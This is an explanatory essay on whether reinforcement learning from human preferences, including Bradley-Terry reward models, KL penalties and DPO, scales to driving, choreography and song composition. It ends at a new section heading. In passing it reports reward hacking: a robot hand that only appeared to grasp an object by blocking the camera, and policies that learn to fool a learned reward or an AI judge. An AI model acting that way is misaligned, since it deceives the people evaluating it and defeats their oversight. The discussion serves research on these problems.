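# Whether learning from human preferences scales to driving, choreography and song composition

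## How a machine learns a goal from human comparisons

Learning from human preferences is a way to train a machine for a task when nobody can write down exactly what counts as doing it well. People compare two examples of the machine's behaviour or work and say which they prefer. A program uses their answers to estimate what people want, and a training algorithm adjusts the machine to fit that estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this on simulated robots and Atari video games. The method has since spread to language models, the systems behind chatbots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) credits it with a decisive part in steering what these models do.

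Driving through a city, composing a song and choreographing a dance are much larger tasks than playing an Atari game. In all three, people can often recognise a good result without being able to define one, which makes the tasks natural candidates for learning from human comparisons. Whether the method carries over to them is an open question, and much depends on the details of the mechanism, especially what the person comparing sees and how much a program can infer from their answer.

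### Why nobody can write the reward

The method builds on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The system being trained is called a policy. It is usually a neural network today, and it takes in an observation and chooses an action. After each action, a reward function returns a number, called the reward. The training algorithm tries many actions and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a whole attempt. For a simulated robot that should run, the reward can be its forward speed, and for a video game, it can be the points scored. The designer supplies the reward function and the algorithm does not correct it, so even a flawless algorithm produces bad behaviour if the reward is badly chosen.

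Choosing a reward function for driving is hard because it has to account for many things. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the experience of passengers, and effects on pedestrians, cyclists and the climate. A designer has to measure all of these and combine them into a single number, which means deciding, for example, how many minutes of delay a slightly lower risk of collision is worth. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and local residents would answer that differently, and driving culture varies by region. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the right reward also depends on the weather and the type of road environment. Knox and colleagues also looked for research on how to measure whether a reward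 function serves the people it affects, and found none.

Designers in this position tend to reward good habits instead of good outcomes, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and found reward shaping in at least 13. Designers rewarded the car for habits such as staying near the centre of its lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. These habits are usually sensible, but a penalty on lane changes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Such exceptions matter more as the algorithm optimises harder.

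With a song, the difficulty starts earlier, because nobody can even list what to measure. A program can check whether the notes fit the key, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) mentions earlier work that used rewards based on music theory. But a melody can follow all these rules and still bore everyone who hears it.

One way around the problem is to record good drivers or songwriters and train the policy to imitate them. Kaufmann and colleagues list the drawbacks of learning a goal from demonstrations. Somebody has to be able to give good ones, the policy has difficulty outperforming the people it learned from, and people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Comparing takes less skill than demonstrating. The person who supplies the comparisons, called a rater here, can say which of two attempts looks more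 like a backflip without being able to do one.

### The 2017 loop

Christiano and colleagues' system trains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, in a repeating cycle. The reward model takes in an observation and an action and predicts a reward, in place of a hand-written reward function.

1. The policy acts in the simulator or the game. At the outset its behaviour is random.
2. The program cuts out two clips of that behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and shows them to a rater. The rater picks the better one, calls it a tie, or answers "can't tell".
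3. The program fits the reward model to the answers collected so far. A tie counts half for each clip, and the program discards every "can't tell".
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to get a high total from the reward model. The policy's behaviour changes, new clips come out of it, and the loop repeats.

In practice these processes run at the same time, so the policy keeps training while people compare its behaviour. A policy may need thousands of hours of experience, more than anyone could watch and rate. The reward model scores every moment that no rater sees. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reports that the person reviews only about 0.1% of the behaviour.

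The program also chooses which clips to show. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers, generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and sent raters the pairs on which the models disagreed most, to ask about those where the answer was least certain. They call this method crude, and some tasks went better when they selected pairs at random instead.

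### The Bradley-Terry model

A rater's answer is a choice, and the policy needs a number. The bridge between them is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two clips and $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the reward that the model predicts for observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$ at step $t$. The predicted probability that a rater prefers the first clip is

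$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

To estimate the probability that a person prefers the first clip, the method adds up the predicted rewards over each clip, raises $e$ to each total, and divides the first clip's result by the sum of both. Chess ratings work on the same principle, since the gap between two players' points gives the odds of a win.

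Suppose the rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. Then $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first clip is 7.39 out of 10.11, or 73%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. This changes the chance to 0.9 × 73% plus 0.1 × 50%, or about 71%.

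Fitting the reward model means choosing $\hat r$ so that the predictions match the answers. The measure of mismatch is the loss

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \Big( \mu(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big),$$

where $\mu(1)$ is 1 if the rater chose the first clip, 0 if the second, and one half for a tie, with $\mu(2)$ making up the rest. In the example, a rater who picks the first clip adds 0.35 to the loss and a rater who picks the second adds 1.23. Training shifts the predicted rewards to bring the sum down, and the surprising answers pull hardest. The 10% allowance limits that pull: no prediction can go above 95% or below 5%, so a single careless click cannot distort the model without bound.

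The formula uses only the difference between the two totals, so totals of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as totals of 2 and 1. The reward model therefore learns which of two clips is better, but not whether either is good. This is why Christiano and colleagues had to set the average and spread of the rewards by hand before training on them.

### What the 2017 experiments found

The benchmark tests used tasks whose true reward the researchers knew but hid from the system. They blacked out the score display in the Atari games. In all tasks, they kept an attempt from ending early when the robot fell over or the player died, because an early ending would have revealed part of the goal. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and a short guide, then compared clips. As a control, the researchers also ran the system with the raters replaced by a program that always preferred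 the clip with more true reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons per task brought the policy close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. On one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers worked clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked raters to favour clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn to walk.

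Results were mixed across the seven Atari games, each of which used 5,500 comparisons. In most games, policies trained on human answers did about as well as those trained on the same number of answers from the program, or slightly worse. Policies trained on the program's answers matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a good deal but never caught up. In Enduro, a driving game that awards points for overtaking, the policy trained on human answers beat ordinary reinforcement learning. A policy that acts at random hardly ever overtakes, so the true reward gives it almost nothing to learn from, whereas human raters gave credit for any progress towards passing a car.

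With human raters, the policy never learned to clear the first level of Qbert. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of the game are confusing and hard to evaluate. Leike, Martic and Legg, describing the same work, write that the system failed to work at all in a couple of games "like Qbert and Breakout".

Human comparisons can also teach behaviours that have no existing reward function. A one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800. In the driving game Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught the policy to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them, though changes in the background confused it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a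 reward function for the backflip by hand, and that it produced a much less elegant flip than the comparisons did.

These results should be discounted somewhat as evidence about larger tasks. Each curve for human raters comes from a single run, while the other curves average three or five runs. In the fifteen benchmark tasks, the raters applied a goal the researchers had already written down; the instructions for Hopper were to prefer the robot whose centre moved further to the right and to break ties by height. Those tests measure how well comparisons convey a known goal, not how well they reveal what people like. The backflip and its companion tasks come closer to testing that, but the researchers made the comparisons themselves and knew what they wanted. Collecting comparisons throughout training also mattered, because the policy picked up bizarre behaviour when they came only from the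 start.

### The later standard form

The robots of 2017 started from random movement, but a language model cannot start from random text, because it would practically never produce a readable sentence for anyone to prefer. The model that Ziegler and colleagues used had a vocabulary of 50,257 word pieces and wrote continuations 24 pieces long, which allows more than $10^{112}$ possible continuations. They therefore began with a base model, a network already trained to imitate existing text (in their case OpenAI's GPT-2), and used comparisons to adjust it.

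The procedure is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. The base model writes several answers to a prompt, and raters choose among them. Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four answers at a time, to spread the effort of reading the prompt over more answers. A reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, learns to predict the raters' choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy, which starts as another copy of the base model. On style tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, raters preferred text from a policy trained with 5,000 human comparisons to the base model's text 86% of the time.

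The training objective has a part that the 2017 system lacked. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, it is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y|x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $\pi_\theta$ the policy, $r_\phi$ the reward model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the base model. For a song generator, $x$ might be a description of the song and $y$ the song itself. The first term is the average learned reward of the policy's outputs. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base model, equal to $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's outputs. For example, an output that the policy produces ten times as often as the base model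 would gets a penalty of $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. The designer sets $\beta$, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to the base model, even when moving away would increase the reward.

The penalty keeps the policy's outputs similar to those in the reward model's data. It also preserves variety, since the easiest way to score highly may be to repeat one successful answer. Ziegler and colleagues note that the penalty also kept text coherent and on topic in their style tasks, where raters judged only the style. The base model thus supplies part of the goal as well as most of the skill. A songwriting system built this way would learn singability and harmony largely from the recordings used to train its base model, and listeners would only be asked which song they would rather hear.

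Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation is short. The policy that maximises the objective above has a known form,

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The formula multiplies the base model's probability for each output by a factor that grows with the reward. If one output has a reward 1 higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, and by about 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5. The term $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Computing it would require a sum over every possible output, which is infeasible for both text and songs.

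Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round. Solved for the reward, it reads $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and two answers to the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$, so the awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing but the policy, the base model and the comparisons:

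$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right],$$

where $y_w$ is the output the rater preferred, $y_l$ the one the rater passed over, and $\sigma$ now stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In words: make the preferred output more likely than it was under the base model, and the other one less likely. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred output and halved that of its rival, the formula implies a two-in-three chance that a rater would choose as this one did. Pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

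In its developers' experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with simpler implementation and more stable training. But standard DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, preferably between outputs of the base model, so raters don't see how the model's behaviour changes during training. In the 2017 system, by contrast, raters compared examples of new behaviour as training continued.

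### Four meanings of "scale"

When Christiano and colleagues wrote of scaling, they meant relative to earlier experiments. The most similar of these used continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom, while the new robots had dozens. Whether the method "scales" to driving, choreography or songs can mean at least four different things, and success in one sense implies little about the others.

The most obvious difficulty is length. An hour's drive contains at least 1,800 clips of the length that the 2017 raters saw, and a four-minute song at least 120. Longer clips supply more context but take longer to judge. A deeper difficulty is that the formula adds up reward moment by moment, and the Atari raters were told to ignore how the player had got into its situation. This suits Pong and a good deal of driving, where harsh braking or a narrow gap is visible on the spot, although Knox and colleagues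 note that much of the value of a drive arrives only at its end. A song depends more on memory. If a change of key in the last chorus works, it is because of the earlier choruses, which a reward model given two seconds at a time cannot access. Choreography falls between the two, since a viewer can judge a single turn in seconds, but not the return of a movement from the opening.

A task can also be larger because more behaviours are possible. A car has few controls, mainly steering and speed, but a driver must use them in an enormous variety of situations. Composing a song doesn't require reacting to anything like traffic, but the number of possible songs is vast. A dance involves many joints moving at once, and more with each added dancer, but gravity and balance rule out most combinations of movements. A base model helps when the range of possible behaviours is large, provided it can already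 produce some good ones.

Some work is harder to judge, whatever the length of the clip. Qbert may have been a small example. OpenAI describes another from the same project: a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the evaluator to be grasping it. On film, reckless overtaking can look safe if nothing happens to be coming the other way. Listeners can hardly be wrong about whether they enjoy a song, but they may misjudge whether they will still want to hear it next month. Anyone can see a dancer stumble, but judging the quality of the movement may take a trained eye.

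Finally, people may want different things. The Bradley-Terry model, as RLHF and DPO use it, assumes that all comparisons reflect a single underlying reward. Suppose 60% of raters firmly prefer one song and 40% just as firmly prefer the other. The fitted rewards will differ by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.4. They would differ by the same amount if every rater had the same faint preference and chose the first song six times in ten, so the fitted rewards don't distinguish a divided audience from a nearly indifferent one. In driving, nearly everyone agrees about the worst outcomes, but people disagree about matters such as how assertively to merge or how much comfort to trade for speed. People agree less about songs and dances, since a quality prized in one tradition may not matter in another. A policy trained on pooled answers from the audiences of two traditions may please neither.

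## Four answers to whether it scales

Researchers have given four main answers to whether learning from comparisons can handle large tasks where success is hard to measure. Optimists expect it to scale with more comparisons and better reward models. Others think it is useful only for refining a system that has already learned its skill from recordings or from rewards a program can measure. A third group expects progress only if raters get help with judging. The most sceptical doubt that preferences are the right thing for a machine to learn, or that anyone can infer them from people's choices. These groups overlap. For example, Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, has also argued for helping the raters.

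### More comparisons and better reward models

The optimistic answer goes back to the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. They required a solution to work on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, let non-experts do the teaching, scale to large problems, and use little human time. They wanted learning a task from preferences to eventually be no harder than learning it from a programmed reward.

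Their confidence was based partly on cost. Renting the computer for one Atari run cost about $25, and 5,000 comparisons took a rater about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. With the two costs so close, they saw little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons further.

Dario Amodei, a co-author then at OpenAI, was more cautious about larger tasks. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), he described the results as limited to very simple environments. He still named driving and writing among the tasks that might benefit, because their rewards are hard to quantify. To make better use of raters' time, he suggested letting people give feedback in words or point to the part of the screen that shows good behaviour.

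*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes the fullest case that learning from human preferences scales. It proposes that a reward model learn from people what a system should achieve, while reinforcement learning works out how to achieve it. Designers can then use a stronger learning algorithm in the same setup whenever one appears. The division also makes rating easier, because a listener who prefers one song to another can leave the algorithm to work out which bar made the difference.

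The case assumes, first, that a reward model can learn people's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues point out that machine learning already learns other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog, given enough labelled examples. The second assumption is that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They compare this to finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, which can take exponential time with known methods, although a proposed trip is quick to check.

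The analogy is imperfect because checking a round trip means following an exact rule, and nobody has such a rule for judging songs. But everyday experience supports the assumption for creative work, since far more people can pick the better of two songs than can write either one. Leike and colleagues concede that the assumption fails for some tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions, where the answer alone gives the judge very little information.

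They also give a reason why the number of comparisons needed might grow more slowly than the task. A system that has already learned to be effective at broad real-world tasks may have picked up concepts close to what people care about, such as fairness and cooperation. People would then only have to teach it how their wishes relate to those concepts, which could take much less feedback than starting from nothing. But they warn that a system that doesn't generalise the way people do may need more than many comparisons.

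The damage a system could do also matters. Leike and colleagues observe that a system choosing music has fewer opportunities to cause damage than one cleaning a room. By that standard, song composition is the safest of the three tasks and driving the most dangerous, because a driving system has to learn about collisions without causing them. Dance falls in between, at least when human dancers have to perform the result.

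Leike and colleagues do not promise success, so the optimistic answer is best read as a bet that research will overcome the obstacles they describe. They list five, any of which could stop the approach: the amount of feedback needed, situations unlike those in the training data, loopholes in the learned reward, outcomes too harmful to risk even once, and policies that fail to learn the right behavior even from a correct reward. They say exploitation of a faulty reward may be the approach's greatest weakness. They also set aside the question of whose preferences a system should follow, and discuss a single system serving a single user.

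### Only a finishing step

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who also worked on Tesla's Autopilot driving system, made the best-known argument against that bet. In *RLHF is just barely RL* (Karpathy, 2024), a post on X, he imagined using RLHF to train AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. AlphaGo learned by playing games and receiving a reward for winning. Under RLHF, raters would instead compare two board positions and pick the one they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a reward model would learn to imitate their "vibe check", and reinforcement learning would train the program to reach positions that scored well on it.

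Karpathy expected this to fail for two reasons. Positions that look good to people are not always winning positions, so the program would be learning the wrong goal. Worse, it would soon find positions that were unlike any the raters had seen but happened to get very high scores from the reward model. For the same reason, he wrote, developers can run RLHF on a language model for only a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

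AlphaGo's famous 37th move in one of its games illustrates the first of these reasons. Leike and colleagues cite it as an example of the brilliance people hope for from machines. No human would have recommended the move, yet it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. Raters comparing board positions might well have marked it down.

The Go example, however, applies less well to songs. In Go, comparisons would replace a perfect reward with an imperfect one. A song has no winning condition, so the realistic alternatives to comparisons are imitation and hand-written rules. Comparisons can also help when a true reward exists, as they did in the driving game Enduro. Karpathy conceded that RLHF is useful for language models, largely because choosing the best of several poems is easier than writing one. He thus accepts the optimists' assumption about judging, but disagrees with them about what happens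 when a machine trains hard on those judgments.

### Why the base model matters so much

The mathematics of the KL penalty makes the finishing-step view more precise. With the prompt left out for simplicity, the formula for the best policy under that penalty, from which DPO also starts, is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, prove it by rewriting the training objective:

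$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right] = \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*].$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for whole sequences of states, the form that would apply to a drive or a dance.

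Suppose a base model writes a certain kind of song, perhaps one with a truly memorable chorus, once in 1,000 tries. Suppose also that such songs get a reward 3 higher than everything else the model writes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 3 means that raters would choose one of these songs over an ordinary one about 95% of the time. With $\beta$ set to 1, training multiplies the odds of such a song by $e^3$, or about 20.1. Its new share of the output is

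$$\frac{0.001 \times 20.1}{0.001 \times 20.1 + 0.999} \approx 0.0197,$$

or about 2%. That is a large improvement, and a user who asks for 50 songs can now expect to find one. But if the base model writes that kind of song only once in a billion tries, the same training raises its share to about one in 50 million. For practical purposes, the song remains out of reach.

The share stops at 2%, despite the raters' overwhelming preference, because a further increase would add more to the KL penalty than to the reward. Writing such songs half the time would raise the average reward by about 1.5, but the penalty would be about 2.8. At 2%, the reward rises by 0.056 and the penalty is 0.040.

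A designer can lower $\beta$. At 0.1, the multiplier becomes $e^{30}$, about ten trillion, and in theory the one-in-a-billion song would make up almost all of the output. But the same multiplier applies to any bad song that the reward model overrates. Reinforcement learning is also limited to reinforcing what the policy produces. Ziegler and colleagues drew 2 million outputs in each training run. At the base model's original rates, that many outputs would include plenty of examples of a one-in-a-thousand song, but would have only about a 1 in 500 chance of including a single one-in-a-billion song.

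Optimists can point to the 2017 experiments in reply. Hopper started without a base model, and random movement practically never produces a backflip. The robot presumably learned to do one because raters could prefer a slightly better attempt to a slightly worse one, and each improvement made the next more likely. A songwriting system could likewise use each trained policy as the base model for another round. If every round multiplied the odds by 20, seven rounds would raise a one-in-a-billion song to better than even odds. In practice, this would require intermediate songs that the policy could already write and that listeners already preferred. Half a backflip is visibly progress toward a whole one, but it is much less clear that a great song has similar intermediate steps.

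The variety the penalty preserves matters more for some tasks than others. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would favour a system that produces the single highest-scoring output every time. That would suit a car, which should choose the best action in each situation, but a songwriting system that always produced the same song would be useless. Karpathy described a milder version of this problem in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, saying that ChatGPT seemed to him to tell about three different jokes when asked for one.

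Korbak and colleagues also note that one method that steers a model towards a target distribution without reinforcement learning gets comparable results, whereas reinforcement learning without the penalty makes the output degenerate. They therefore attribute RLHF's success more to keeping the model close to the base model than to maximising reward. They admit their account is preliminary. For instance, it doesn't explain why the learned reward in one set of experiments rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence.

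### Rewards that a program can check

In 2024, Karpathy wrote that nobody had convincingly shown full reinforcement learning on a language model in an open-ended domain at scale. That soon needed updating, at least for mathematics and code. In a November 2025 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Karpathy argued that a system can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each. In another post, which Willison quoted that December, Karpathy described training on automatically checkable rewards as a major new stage in building language models.

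Driving meets these conditions in part. A simulator can restart a drive, run many attempts and detect collisions, but it has no ready measure of courtesy. A simulated dancer can also practise endlessly, with automatic rewards for staying upright or landing on the beat. A song generator can make as many attempts as the computing budget allows, but no program can reliably identify the good ones. On the finishing-step view, measurable rewards could therefore supply much of the training for driving that would otherwise have to come from comparisons, while for songs that training has to come from imitation.

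The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* illustrates the proportions of training with a metaphor from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. Learning from vast amounts of existing data is the cake, training on worked examples is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. The lecture adds that reinforcement learning may now use a larger share of the computing than this metaphor implies for systems that carry out tasks on their own.

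Karpathy's position has softened. In October 2025, he told Patel that a language model used as a judge might provide a usable reward for 10 or 20 training steps, but not for 100 or 1,000, because the system in training would learn to fool it. In April 2026, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), he still contrasted code, which either passes a test or fails it, with writing, which is much harder to judge explicitly. But in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), an edited transcript, he says that almost everything can be made checkable to some extent, and that a panel of language models might judge writing reasonably well. He suspects developers have no good reward for aesthetics yet, but sees no fundamental obstacle to one. If he is right, the boundary between finishing step and main training method will move as judging improves.

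### Help for the raters

Leike and colleagues expected unaided people to have trouble judging work that is highly technical, very complex or unfamiliar, and work whose effects appear only later. More comparisons from the same raters wouldn't help there, because the raters would keep missing the same things. Leike's group proposed using the same method to train assistants on narrower tasks, then having those assistants help people judge the larger task.

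They illustrate this with a machine that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every judgement would be slow and expensive, so assistants would summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a related method called iterated amplification, which builds the training signal for a hard problem out of solutions to easier ones. They tested it on algorithmic problems, which have exact answers, so the results give little evidence about tasks that depend on taste.

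An experiment by Ziegler and colleagues shows why raters might need help. After 60,000 comparisons, their summarising models had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the original text. Raters significantly preferred these summaries to human-written reference summaries, possibly because some raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. If so, more comparisons of the same kind would have reinforced the copying. However, the researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy and had said nothing against copying, so clearer instructions might have helped as much as an assistant.

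This answer depends on splitting a judgement into parts that are easier than the original task and together cover everything important. Leike and colleagues warn that if the parts leave out some aspect of the work, the system may change that aspect in ways nobody wants. They also leave open whether an assistant's small mistakes would lead to larger ones in the systems it helps to train.

A drive seems fairly easy to judge in parts. Assistants could search hours of footage for near misses, broken rules and sudden braking, and a person could then weigh what they found. A song seems harder to judge this way, because every part may be fine while the whole is dull. But listeners could still judge the whole song themselves, with an assistant to remind them how a theme first appeared or play two distant passages back to back. A similar tool could help someone watching a long dance notice when a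 movement returns.

### The wrong target, or an unreadable one

The three answers so far assume that a machine should learn what people prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects that assumption. It argues that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values. A viewer may prefer one dance because it is more graceful, because it is more daring, or because it looks less painful for the dancers. A comparison records the same answer in each case, so a reward model trained on it may score the next dance on the wrong quality.

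They also argue that some values have no common scale. Philosophers have a test for this. Suppose a listener can't say whether a certain requiem is better or worse than a certain dance track. If the two were exactly equal, the listener would prefer a slightly better recording of the requiem to the dance track. But the listener may still be unable to choose, and then a single number for each piece can't describe their preferences. The Bradley-Terry model nevertheless gives every piece a single number, and the 2017 system discarded every "can't tell" answer.

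Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards that suit a system's social role and that the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. This is easiest to imagine for driving, because society already expects drivers to obey traffic law and take care around pedestrians, even if a passenger would rather go faster. Choreographers also have duties, such as protecting dancers from injury. Songwriters have fewer agreed standards, so the proposal offers less guidance on what makes a song good. Raters could still compare drives, but they would judge which one better meets the standard, not which one they would enjoy more.

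Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) raise a similar doubt on more technical grounds in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They separate problems that better practice within RLHF could solve from those that would require a different method. In their view, the second group includes the difficulty of capturing even one person's values in a reward function and the impossibility of representing a diverse society with a single one. They want developers to combine RLHF with other safeguards rather than abandon it.

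Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, shares the worry about evidence but not the objection to preferences. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. But behaviour can mislead. Lee Sedol, the Go champion whom AlphaGo beat, played some losing moves, and it would be wrong to infer that he wanted to lose.

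Christiano and colleagues describe their system as a special case of a framework that Russell helped develop, in which a person and a robot cooperate towards a goal that only the person knows. In their version, the person can communicate only by stating preferences between clips. The Bradley-Terry formula treats the person's mistakes as random noise, which averages out as answers accumulate, but systematic mistakes don't average out. If raters regularly overlook a cyclist at the edge of the picture, going from a thousand comparisons to a million will only reinforce that blind spot. Russell's approach would be to model how people make mistakes more accurately, which could make comparisons much more informative. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still object that preferences are the wrong thing to measure.

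How much conflicting preferences matter depends on whom the result affects. A songwriting system can keep a separate reward model for each listener to avoid much of the conflict between tastes, but it must still weigh values that have no common scale. A car can adapt only partly to its passenger's preferences, because other people use the same road.

### What the answers imply for the three tasks

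The holders of these views have written little about choreography or songs, so most of the predictions below are inferences from their premises.

| Answer | Driving | Choreography | Song |
|---|---|---|---|
| More comparisons and better reward models (Christiano and colleagues; Leike and colleagues) | Comparisons of simulated drives teach safe and considerate driving. Rare dangers make this the most expensive case. | People who can't dance can still train a good choreographer. Quality rises with the number of comparisons. | The most favourable case: many people can judge, and a bad song harms nobody. |
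| Only a finishing step (Karpathy; Korbak and colleagues) | Imitation and measurable rewards supply most of the skill. Comparisons adjust comfort and manners. | Comparisons improve dances similar to those in the recordings, but rarely lead to a new style. | Good songs become more frequent, but kinds that the base model almost never writes stay out of reach. |
| Help for the raters (Leike and colleagues; Christiano) | Progress stalls while raters overlook rare dangers, and resumes when tools find them. | Progress stalls at what an untrained eye can see, unless assistants point out structure and technique. | Raters can judge a short passage unaided, but need help with long-range form and lasting appeal. |
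| The wrong target, or an unreadable one (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues; Casper and colleagues; Russell) | A car can please its passengers and still treat others badly. It needs agreed standards or a better model of human error. | One pooled reward blurs traditions that prize different things. | Training favours songs that win quick comparisons, which may not be the songs people come to value. |

Four disagreements underlie these predictions. The first is whether the number of judgements needed stays manageable as tasks get longer, as the optimists' case requires. The second is how soon a policy learns to exploit the reward model. Karpathy's objection depends on this, and is much weaker if a learned reward can stay reliable through long training. The third is whether people can judge such work and agree about it. Both the case for assistants and much of the case against preferences depend on the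 answer. The fourth is whether to look for a better algorithm in richer feedback, automatic checks for more kinds of work, tools for raters, or better models of how people choose and make mistakes.

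## What has been tried in driving

A program can measure more aspects of driving than of songs or dances. In a simulator, it has the position of every vehicle and pedestrian, so it can count collisions and traffic violations and measure progress towards the destination. Recorded drives allow similar checks once someone has marked the positions of the other road users.

The checks miss other parts of good driving. Squeezing into a gap so that the driver behind has to brake is rude, even if it causes no collision and breaks no rule. Limits on braking and steering can serve as a proxy for comfort, but a smooth pass half a metre from a cyclist will still alarm most passengers. No list of rules covers everything that may turn up in the road. Dorsa Sadigh, a roboticist at Stanford University, has pointed out that people want more from a car than collision avoidance. Most experiments with human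 judgement in driving address what the checks miss.

### Expert scores for unusual events

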